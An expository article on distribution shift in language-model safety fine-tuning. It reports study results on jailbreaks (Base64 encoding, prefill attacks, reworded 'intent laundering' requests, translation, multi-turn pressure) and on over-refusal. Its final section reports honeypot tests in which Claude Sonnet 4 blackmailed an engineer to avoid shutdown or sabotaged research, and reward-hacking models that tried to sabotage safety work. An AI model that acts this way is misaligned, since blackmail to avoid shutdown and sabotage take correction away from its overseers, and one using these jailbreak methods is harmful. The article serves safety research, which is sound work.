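# Train-test mismatch and distribution shift in safety fine-tuning of language models

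## What train-test mismatch means for a safety-trained language model

Safety fine-tuning uses examples or rewards to teach a language model, after its general training, to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. The training uses a finite set of prompts and responses, but people then use the model on other prompts, often with software tools attached, in long conversations, and sometimes to continue an answer it did not begin. Train-test mismatch, or distribution shift, is the difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. For example, nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was chat without tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this was enough for chat but not for models that act through tools.

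### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chat assistants run on autoregressive models, which write one token at a time. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token given everything before it, and the software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a huge text collection, and training adjusts its parameters (the numerical weights) to reduce the error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

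A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model on them with the same next-token loss, usually computed only on the response tokens, so that it learns to write answers and not questions. For safety, they include harmful requests paired with refusals. Too many of these pairs lead to over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) checks for this with harmless prompts that look dangerous.

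In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to a prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a related method that uses less compute and needs no reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

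The user's message is only part of the input to a deployed assistant. A template joins the conversation into one sequence and marks who is speaking. The sequence often opens with a system prompt, which is text from the company or developer running the service. The system prompt might set the date or the assistant's manner, and the user normally does not see it. Tool descriptions and earlier turns go into the same sequence. Here, "prompt" means everything in the sequence before the model's response.

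### The same loss, averaged over different contexts

At step $t$ of a response, the model has two things to go on: the prompt $x$ and the response so far, $y_{<t}$. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, write the pair as $s = (x, y_{<t})$, and "context" will mean this pair. Let $\ell_\theta(s)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ in context $s$. Supervised fine-tuning makes the following average small:

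$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell_\theta(s)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $d_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of contexts in the training data. Users experience a different average:

$$R_{\text{use}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{use}}}\big[\ell_\theta(s)\big]$$

Here $d_{\text{use}}$ is the deployment distribution, the mix of prompts, tools, histories and partial outputs that the model receives in real use. Both lines use the same model and loss, and only the contexts differ. For safety, $\ell$ is often more naturally defined as 1 when the model goes on to give a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, which makes each average a failure rate. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, draw a similar contrast between training data and deployment queries,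 and add that the distribution of those queries keeps changing. A sample of real prompts therefore becomes less representative over time.

A low training loss guarantees a low deployment risk if no context is much more common in use than in training. Let $w(s) = d_{\text{use}}(s)/d_{\text{train}}(s)$ be the ratio of a context's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If $w(s)$ never exceeds some number $C$, then $R_{\text{use}} \le C \cdot L_{\text{train}}$, because losses are never negative. But if some contexts occur in use and never in training, no finite $C$ exists. The model's behaviour in those contexts doesn't affect $L_{\text{train}}$, so a model with zero training loss can still behave very badly in them.

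A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model fails on 1% of familiar contexts, the kind its training covered, and on 40% of unfamiliar ones. A test made only of familiar contexts gives a failure rate of 1%. If 5% of real use is unfamiliar, the true rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 0.95\% + 2.00\% = 2.95\%.$$

Suppose a safety-trained model fails 1% of the time in a test that covers only familiar contexts, but 40% of the time in unfamiliar contexts, which make up 5% of its use. Its true failure rate is then 2.95%, almost three times the test result, and about two thirds of the failures come from the unfamiliar contexts. A bigger test of the same kind would only estimate the 1% more precisely. Relying on it could also lead the developer to work on the wrong failures. Halving the failure rate in familiar contexts lowers the true rate to about 2.5%, while halving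 it in unfamiliar contexts lowers it to 1.95%, yet only the smaller gain would show up in the test. In practice, the developer knows neither the 5% nor the 40%. A model may also pick up signs that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and its behaviour in the test may then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use even when the topics match.

Published measurements show the same pattern, though less starkly. Kumar and colleagues took versions of three open models (8 to 9 billion parameters) with the built-in safety behaviour removed, retrained them on cleaned safety data, and tested them on three collections of harmful requests from other sources. When they sorted the prompts by type of harm, the categories that each made up under 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. After standard DPO,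 the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in these categories and 16.5% in the rest. Weighting the two rates by the training proportions gives an overall rate of about 18.3%, and weighting them by the test proportions gives about 21.6%, so the change of mix alone raises the harmful response rate by about three percentage points. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from differences in difficulty rather than coverage. The test collections are also benchmarks, so the 39% does not estimate how common these categories are in real use.

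Even without a guarantee, much of a model's safety training can carry over to requests from another source. In the same experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that standard DPO cut LLaMA-3-8B's harmful response rate on AdvBench, one of the three test collections, from 93.8% to 15.6%. Theory allows for this but does not ensure it. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), bounds on a model's error in a new domain generally have three parts: its error in the old domain, the distance between the two input distributions, and a term for the inherent difficulty of the transfer, which cannot be estimated from the data. Training directly reduces the old-domain error but may leave the other two parts unchanged.

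### Prompt mismatch and prefix mismatch

A context consists of a prompt $x$ and the partial response $y_{<t}$ that the model has to continue. The distribution of contexts is $d(x, y_{<t}) = p(x)\,p(y_{<t} \mid x)$, and either factor can differ between training and use. Prompt mismatch is a difference in $p(x)$, which can involve the prompts' wording, language, format, length or tools. Prefix mismatch is a difference in $p(y_{<t} \mid x)$, and it can arise even on a prompt that appeared word for word in the training data.

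Prompt mismatch can arise without an attacker. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained 81 models on real user prompts from particular periods, groups of users or regions, and compared each with a model trained on prompts from the test setting. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, as judged by GPT-4o. This figure doesn't measure how much worse their responses were. It also concerns how well models follow instructions, and safe behaviour might be more or less sensitive to mismatch. An early safety result points the same way. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, produced less toxic text than its predecessor GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but Türkoğlu notes that this advantage disappeared when the prompt did not ask for it.

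Prefix mismatch comes from how supervised fine-tuning works. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens in the dataset, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Wang and colleagues define exposure bias as the loss on the model's own prefixes minus the loss on the training prefixes. The discussion of training on the model's own outputs covers how such errors compound over a long response.

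A prefill can give a safety-trained model an unfamiliar prefix more directly. It is text placed at the start of the model's response or reasoning, which the model must then continue. Developers use prefills to fix an output format, and attackers use them to supply the opening words of a harmful answer. If every refusal in the training data begins at the first word of the response, the model has no examples of what to do once a harmful answer is under way. After standard DPO, Yi-1.5-9B, one of the models that Kumar and colleagues trained, gave harmful responses to between 2.1% and 17.8% of requests on the three ordinary test collections. Its attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives a harmful answer) was 34.2% under a prefill attack.

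*Select and Improve* (2026) contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which draws both prompts and responses from a dataset, with reinforcement learning, which draws prompts from a dataset but samples responses from the model being trained. Training on these sampled responses, called on-policy data, brings the training prefixes closer to those of ordinary use, but the prompts are still whichever ones the developers collected. Reinforcement learning also does little about prefills. A model that already refuses from the first word will rarely write a harmful opening itself, so training will rarely include the contexts that an attacker can create directly by prefilling.

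Masked encoders such as BERT learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, but their training inputs contain a special mask symbol that never appears in use. To reduce this mismatch, BERT's designers mixed different kinds of input at the hidden positions. This precedent raises the question of whether training on partly corrupted contexts could also help models that write one token at a time.

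### Covariate shift and the limits of reweighting

Statisticians call the simplest version of the problem covariate shift. In the definition that *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) restates, the distribution of inputs changes between training and testing, but the distribution of the correct output for a given input does not. Both kinds of mismatch fit this definition if we treat the whole context $s$ as the input and assume that the right way to continue from each context stays the same. If a developer changes its policy on what the model should refuse, some training targets become wrong even in familiar contexts, and the problem is no longer covariate shift.

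The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio $w(s)$ from above. If requests in Portuguese make up 10% of use and 2% of training, each Portuguese example counts five times. Where the training data cover everything that occurs in use, the weighted training average equals the deployment risk exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{train}}}\big[w(s)\,\ell_\theta(s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{use}}}\big[\ell_\theta(s)\big]$$

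The coverage condition is demanding for language models. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states it as a requirement that every input possible in testing also be possible in training. Even when it holds, a few rare examples can receive very large weights, which makes the model depend heavily on them.

Weighting can't account for contexts that are missing from the training data, because there are no examples to weight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted average is then below the true risk for every classifier, provided the loss is always positive. In the example where the true failure rate is 2.95%, familiar contexts make up all of the training data but only 95% of use, so each example gets a weight of 0.95 and the weighted failure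 rate is 0.95%. This is further from the true rate than the unweighted 1%. The missing two percentage points come from contexts with no training examples.

Fang and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which the training points filled only the left half of a square and the test points filled all of it. In one arrangement of the classes, the weighted classifier did well because the pattern on the left happened to extend to the right. In another, it failed completely. No choice of weights on the training points could have distinguished the two cases.

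The effect of weighting can also fade as a neural network trains. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights have a large effect early in training, but that for most ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 the effect disappears after enough passes over the data. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), came to the same conclusion. Short fine-tuning runs may keep more of the effect, but weighting still would not help with contexts missing from the training data.

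Fang and colleagues propose finding data from the uncovered region and training on them directly, while keeping the weights for the region where the two distributions overlap. For a safety-trained model, someone has to collect or construct the missing contexts. One way to construct them is corruption, which means deliberately changing the training context while keeping the target correct. The change can involve hidden, replaced or harmful tokens, or altered activations inside the network. The corruption rate is the share of examples or tokens changed this way, and the clean share is the rest. A recovery example applies corruption to prefix mismatch. The response begins badly, perhaps with the first sentence of a harmful answer, and the target is the safe continuation.

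## Comparing safety data with the prompts a model meets in use

A developer can look for prompt mismatch before training by comparing the planned safety data with the prompts the model will receive. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) explained that the two are likely to differ because pretraining covers a larger and more varied range of text than safety training does. The model therefore acquires abilities that its safety data don't cover. They called the result mismatched generalization, in which the model can handle some kinds of input but doesn't respond to them safely.

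Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had probably learned to read it in pretraining, and both answered encoded requests of a kind they refused in plain English. They also described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions works against training to refuse. Attacks based on these two weaknesses succeeded on over 96% of the test prompts, including all 32 drawn from the developers' red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output). That figure doesn't separate the two causes, and the models are long out of date.

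Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They fine-tuned two versions of a small LLaMA-3.2 model to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-record tasks in a simulated browser. One version's teacher followed safety rules, such as not saving personal information without notifying the user, while the other's had no such rules. On tasks from the training set, imitation errors were similar, at 16.5 with the safe teacher and 15.8 with the other. On new tasks, they were 25.9 and 16.9. These errors measure distance from the teacher's actions, so a larger error does not necessarily mean more harm.

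Slutzky and colleagues suggest that the correct safe action changes more sharply from task to task than the correct action without safety rules. For a mapping $f$ from tasks $\theta$ to actions, the Lipschitz constant measures the steepest such change:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{\theta \neq \theta'} \frac{\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta') \rVert}{\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert}$$

A mapping with a higher constant is generally harder to learn from a limited set of tasks. For a class of linear control problems, the constant with safety requirements is provably at least some multiple of the constant without them. That multiple can be arbitrarily large, but in some systems it is below one, so the theorem doesn't show that safety requirements make the mapping harder to learn in those systems.

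*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for models that act through tools. In its tasks, a model could gain by exceeding its permissions. Safety training reduced these violations, and the improvement carried over when the experimenters changed the documents, the tool expressions and the wording of the permission. It also held when separate limits for each account replaced a single overall allowance. The model used wider permissions when it was given them, so training had not simply made it overcautious. These tests kept the underlying rule and mostly changed how the task expressed it, whereas Slutzky and colleagues changed the task. Safe behaviour in agents may therefore carry over to new wording better than to new tasks. Wording seems to matter much more for harmful requests in chat.

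### Overt wording in the public benchmarks

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that many researchers use to test safety training. They found that both rely heavily on "triggering cues", words and phrases with an overt negative or sensitive connotation. Some cues, such as "steal" or "commit identity theft", have that connotation on their own, while others, such as "without getting caught", gain it from context.

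The requests also repeat one another. Golchin and Wetter converted each request into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and compared the embeddings in pairs. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 items were near-identical to another item at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its items had a duplicate, while 3.5% of the comparison sample did.

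This repetition makes a good score less reassuring. If a model gives no harmful answers to $n$ independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Golchin and Wetter kept only 207 AdvBench items after removing duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, which raises the bound to about 1.4%. Both bounds apply only to requests like those in the benchmark.

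They then rewrote the requests to remove the cues while keeping the harmful intent, and tested ten models. On AdvBench, mean attack success was 3.86% with the original requests and 87.54% with the rewritten ones. On HarmBench, the rewriting raised it from 10.55% to 79.10%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the AdvBench figure rose from 1.93% to 82.61%. The effect was just as large on StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the rewriting, where the mean rose from 3.54% to 88.06%.

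Whether the rewriting keeps a request's intent is harder to establish than the size of the effect. A rewritten request counted as a success only if the answer was both unsafe, relative to the original intent, and practical. GPT-5.1, which had also rewritten the requests, made these judgements. Three human experts checked 100 answers, and the model agreed with their majority verdict on safety 90% of the time and on practicality 94%. This is decent evidence that many of the answers were harmful. But the rewriting also moved requests into fictional or abstract settings, so the rise of roughly 70 to 85 points doesn't measure the effect of the cues alone.

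Two other studies suggest that the cues explain only part of why models refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a regression in which harmful content predicted refusal more strongly than trigger words did, with coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested a much smaller change, replacing only the word in a harmful prompt that most encouraged refusal. Refusals fell, but the harmfulness score of the responses rose by at most 0.04. Golchin and Wetter's result is best read as strong evidence that a low score on these benchmarks doesn't carry over to reworded requests.

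They also argue that real attackers rarely use such overt language, but they did not compare the benchmarks with logged prompts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) gives some reason to doubt the claim. An automatic classifier rated the user's text as toxic in about 5% of the study's 2.2 million conversations, so overt language is not rare in real use, although toxic text need not be a request for dangerous help. The study can't show how often harmful requests avoid overt language, because it counts a harmful request in polite, neutral words as a normal conversation. Some studies exclude conversations flagged as toxic, as *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) did when it drew on 3.2 million conversations from a dataset called WildChat. Nobody seems to know what share of real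 harmful requests lacks overt language.

### Language, tense and style

Translation was once a reliable way around safety training. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) cites a 2023 result in which translation attacks succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time. Recent models vary much more. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 HarmBench requests into dozens of languages and tested open models on them. Attack success in English did not predict attack success in other languages. After translation, it rose from 0% to an average of 13.7% for Olmo-3.1-32B, fell from 13.0% to 5.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, and stayed at or below 0.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B.

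Averaging safety results over languages can still hide sharp differences between them. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) grouped 18 languages into four tiers by available resources and found that safety changed abruptly between the second and third tiers in every model tested. Inside the models, harmful requests in low-resource languages only weakly activated the directions associated with refusal. The refusal mechanism was intact, but these requests did not trigger it, which is close to what Wei and colleagues had proposed.

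Changing the language of a request can also make a model produce less harmful content. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) compared English and Korean versions of requests about national security and public safety, and found that models tended to produce less harmful content in Korean. When they removed the jailbreak framing and asked directly, closed models still produced slightly less in Korean, but open models produced more. A developer who finds a language missing from the safety data therefore has reason to test the model in it, since comparing the data with users' prompts can't show whether the model will be too permissive or too cautious.

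Translated requests also lack the local detail of real prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the people, groups and events in some translated requests with ones from the target culture. On the HarmBench requests, this raised average attack success for only one of the eight models, Apertus-8B, from 10.1% to 12.2%. But it exposed individual failures that the plain translations had missed.

There is less evidence on tense. Kaur lists past-tense rewordings, along with encoded and role-play versions, among the published attacks that get around refusals that depend on particular wording. A developer can easily check tense and style by counting how many safety prompts are direct commands, how many describe something that has already happened, and how many appear inside a story or a longer document, then making the same counts in a sample of real prompts.

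### Turns, length, system prompts and tools

The number of turns has some of the largest measured effects. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested medical conversations in which the user had said they intended to self-treat. The share of unsafe answers rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 96.2%, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest, at 24.4%. First-turn results poorly predicted which models would stay safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower unsafe rate than GPT-5.4 Mini at the first turn, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer after a safe first one.

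Models can also become less safe as a conversation gets longer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all responses were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of depth. Much later in the conversations, the simulated user's messages often became milder, but the assistant's responses did not become correspondingly safer. The safety of a response therefore depends on more than the latest message, and a dataset of single-turn requests leaves out the earlier conversation.

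Length can have an effect of its own, though the best measurement concerns guard models, which are classifiers that screen text for unsafe content. *LongGuard* (2026) hid unsafe passages in harmless text. As the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe inputs that the guards caught fell from 76% to 25%. When repeats of the unsafe passage filled the space instead, the share fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text rather than from length. A chat model may respond to dilution differently.

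The one relevant finding on system prompts is a side observation in *Introspective Coupling* (2026). Role-play system prompts written to push a model towards refusing or complying, such as one for a children's homework programme, very rarely turned an answer into a refusal. This suggests that refusals are fairly stable when only the stated role changes, but it provides little evidence about long operator instructions. Tool use is a larger gap in safety data, as the chat-only data for Claude 4 showed, and the customer-record experiment suggests that covering some tool tasks may not be enough for others.

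Checking each axis separately can miss gaps in their combinations. For example, a training set could contain many languages and many long conversations but no long conversations in Hausa. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports that single-turn translation attacks in low-resource African languages became much less effective between 2023 and 2026, while multi-turn attacks in the same languages still work about as often as in English. Its audit found no native-written, multi-turn safety data of verified quality for the languages it covered.

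These effects can't be ranked because the studies score harm differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that the measured unsafe rate on one benchmark's prompts was 0.97 with that benchmark's own scorer and 0.12 with another's. A developer comparing axes should use one scorer throughout.

### Distance measures and what they miss

The comparisons so far require someone to name the axis first. A distance measure compares two sets of prompts as wholes and can pick up differences that nobody thought to list. With embeddings, a simple version looks for the nearest safety prompt to each logged prompt $z$:

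$$g(z) = 1 - \max_{x \in D} \cos\big(e(x), e(z)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of safety prompts and $e$ is the embedding model. A large $g(z)$ means the safety data contain nothing close to $z$. Reading the logged prompts with the largest $g(z)$ is more useful than averaging $g$ over all logged prompts, since an average can hide a small group of prompts that the safety data don't cover.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.19, but between benchmark prompts and real queries it was only 0.055. A simpler method based on word frequencies gave almost the same result, 0.18 and 0.057. Part of this contrast may reflect how narrow the benchmarks are, because two randomly chosen real queries might also have little in common. Maximum mean discrepancy, which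 Kaur also used, allows for this. With a similarity function $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)]$$

where $x, x'$ come from one set and $z, z'$ from the other. It too separated the benchmarks from the real queries, but the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from ordinary use.

The comparison also depends on which logs represent real use. Kaur treats LMSYS-Chat-1M as ordinary traffic, and notes that no large public collection of real attack traffic exists to compare with. But according to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M consists of sessions in which people were probing and comparing models, with many adversarial and explicit prompts. The dataset also dates from 2023. A developer's own logs are a better reference, and the developer can later replay production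 conversations to test the finished model. Comparing single messages also loses some information. In a sample of 171 security and privacy prompts, *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* found 10 that depended on earlier context.

Embeddings mostly reflect topic and phrasing. They may place a harmful request and its harmless look-alike close together, even though the correct responses differ.

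Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It should flag unusual inputs such as encoded text, but it is much less useful for harmful requests in ordinary prose. Creo and colleagues measured average log-likelihood and other signs of complexity in about 104,000 of their conversations. Toxic and normal conversations differed negligibly on nearly all of these measures, including log-likelihood. The largest difference, in length, was small. Because the comparison relies on the toxicity labels, it doesn't cover harmful requests without overtly toxic language.

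A third method is to train a classifier to tell safety prompts from logged prompts. Accuracy near 50% on held-out examples, with sets of equal size, means that this classifier can't distinguish them. If it gives a prompt $z$ a probability $c(z)$ of coming from the logs, the prompt's importance weight is approximately

$$w(z) \approx \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{use}}} \cdot \frac{c(z)}{1 - c(z)}$$

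where $n_{\text{train}}$ and $n_{\text{use}}$ are the sizes of the two sets. With equal sets, a probability of 0.9 means the prompt is about nine times as common in use. The weakness of this method is that the classifier may succeed for trivial reasons. If every safety prompt ends with a full stop and users rarely bother, it can reach high accuracy without finding anything relevant to safety. The developer has to read the prompts it is most confident about, remove such giveaways and train it again.

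These distances don't measure how often a model fails. Korean text is far from English on any measure of wording, but many models were safer in Korean. Models trained on the same data can also fail on different prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 models from an earlier project, DataDecide, which had pretrained them on 25 datasets with three random seeds each. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

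Models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 between separate runs on the same data, barely higher than the 0.779 between runs on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs of models that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. Pretraining data had more influence on how often a model failed than on which prompts it failed on, accounting for about half of the variance in failure rate. All these models had a billion parameters or fewer, so the numbers may differ for large ones. Still, the prompts that made the last model fail are probably a weak guide to which prompts will make a newly pretrained successor fail.

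Unrelated models also differ in which prompts they answer harmfully. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 509 of 6,000 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven.

### Safety data from real use, and harmless look-alikes

Developers can respond to a measured gap by building safety data from what users write. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes two early examples. ToxicChat has 10,166 labelled samples from conversations with the chatbot Vicuna, and the other is a set of 1,405 jailbreak prompts gathered from Reddit, Discord and other sites. Both are small for training data, and people have had time to change their methods since.

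WildJailbreak takes only its tactics from real use, which allows a larger dataset. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), its creators had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven tactics seen in real jailbreak attempts. They paired each result with the refusal written for the plain version, which gave 82,728 harmful examples. The prompts averaged 142 tokens in one sample, compared with 18 in HarmBench. The underlying requests are still synthetic, so the dataset is more likely to narrow the gap in style than the gap in what people ask for. Chang and colleagues included WildJailbreak in their models' safety training, and the models still failed to refuse about 28% of adversarial prompts after correction for scoring errors. That figure doesn't show how much WildJailbreak helped, because there were no matching models trained on everything except WildJailbreak.

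WildJailbreak also contains 78,710 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. If every training prompt containing "steal" calls for a refusal, the model can learn to refuse based on that word alone. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this with five words, including "steal", "kill" and "drug". Each training set used the same 256 harmful requests, with a refusal statement added only to the responses to requests containing one of the words. The trained models complied less often with harmless prompts containing that word, but their behaviour on other prompts barely changed.

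The association can extend beyond single words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of a training request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents. With the harmful part removed, the request becomes a question about opening a filing cabinet legally, which the model can also learn to refuse. Refusals became less common as the experimenters reworded such harmless prompts to be less like the harmful originals. Relying on surface features can thus lead a model to refuse harmless prompts that share those features and answer harmful prompts that lack them.

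Harmless look-alikes break the association, because the same words then appear with both kinds of response. Neuwinger and colleagues built theirs by filling the same sentence templates with either harmful or harmless details. Training on the combined data improved resistance to attacks in languages other than English and reduced over-refusal. Their tests of existing models also suggest that safety doesn't require much over-refusal. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B both had attack success of about 0.4% on translated HarmBench requests, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts, while Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5%.

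Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are hard to write well. Human experts agreed with 91% of Neuwinger and colleagues' harmful labels but only 65% of their harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional version of a harmful request still seemed harmful. Some of the measured over-refusal may therefore be reasonable caution, and training on such examples without checking them could teach a model to answer requests it should refuse.

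## Choosing training prompts and documents so that safe behaviour carries over

A developer can collect prompts only from existing uses, and can't write an example for every situation a model will encounter. The training data therefore has to teach behaviour that carries over to situations it doesn't cover. The safety data for the Claude 4 models was nearly all chat, and the models sometimes behaved very badly as agents (models that act through tools). Kutasov and colleagues later compared several ways to teach safe behaviour that carries over.

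### Why Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent

The main tests were honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. In one, the model reads a company's email and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. It can then try to blackmail the engineer. The other two scenarios give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three scenarios.

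Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. They concluded that this lack of coverage was largely responsible.

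In a research-sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name than when it called the AI Claude. This fits the idea that the model was continuing a dramatic story, and that its safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude. The name explains only part of the behaviour, because the rate of misbehaviour was still high when the AI was called Claude.

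The other evidence came from testing remedies. Better safety examples reduced the misbehaviour, and so did adding pretraining-style documents without changing the later fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning reduced it further, even in a baseline model without the new data, which would be surprising if the safety rewards were causing the misbehaviour.

This evidence counts more strongly against faulty safety rewards as the cause of misbehaviour than against side effects of other training. The reinforcement learning run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it did not test the effects of training on coding or other abilities. Good safety data might also reduce misbehaviour regardless of what caused it, so a remedy that works does not necessarily identify the cause.

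Other training can also have harmful side effects that safety training is too narrow to fix. MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025) trained models that knew about reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than doing the task. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the models learned to exploit their training environments and at about the same point began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work. Chat-style safety training then made the models behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

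### Examples that give reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical shortcut, and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model did not take the shortcut. Fine-tuning on these reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their reward-model scores worked even worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model's scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in such settings.

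Changing how the model explained its choices had a much larger effect. They added an instruction $i$ to the system prompt while a model $q$ was writing the responses, then removed it before training:

$$y \sim q(\cdot \mid i, x), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The trained model $p_\theta$ therefore learned to respond to the plain prompt $x$ as if it had received the instruction. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans. Responses written under this instruction discussed the ethics of the situation more often than the earlier responses, which had often just ignored the shortcut. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the training set grew from roughly 29 million to 85 million tokens.

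The same action had very different effects depending on the text around it. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the instruction also asked for openness and deference to humans, so the new responses may have differed in the values they expressed as well as in how fully they explained them. The explanations appeared in the visible response because the models' separate hidden reasoning was turned off.

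Another variant put a bad instruction into the training prompt and left it there. The system prompt told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, but the response that followed was well behaved. Kutasov and colleagues report that this reduced misalignment by more. It is a form of corruption, because the context gets worse while the target stays correct. (Inoculation prompting, by contrast, pairs a bad instruction with a bad response, so that the model won't behave that way without the instruction.)

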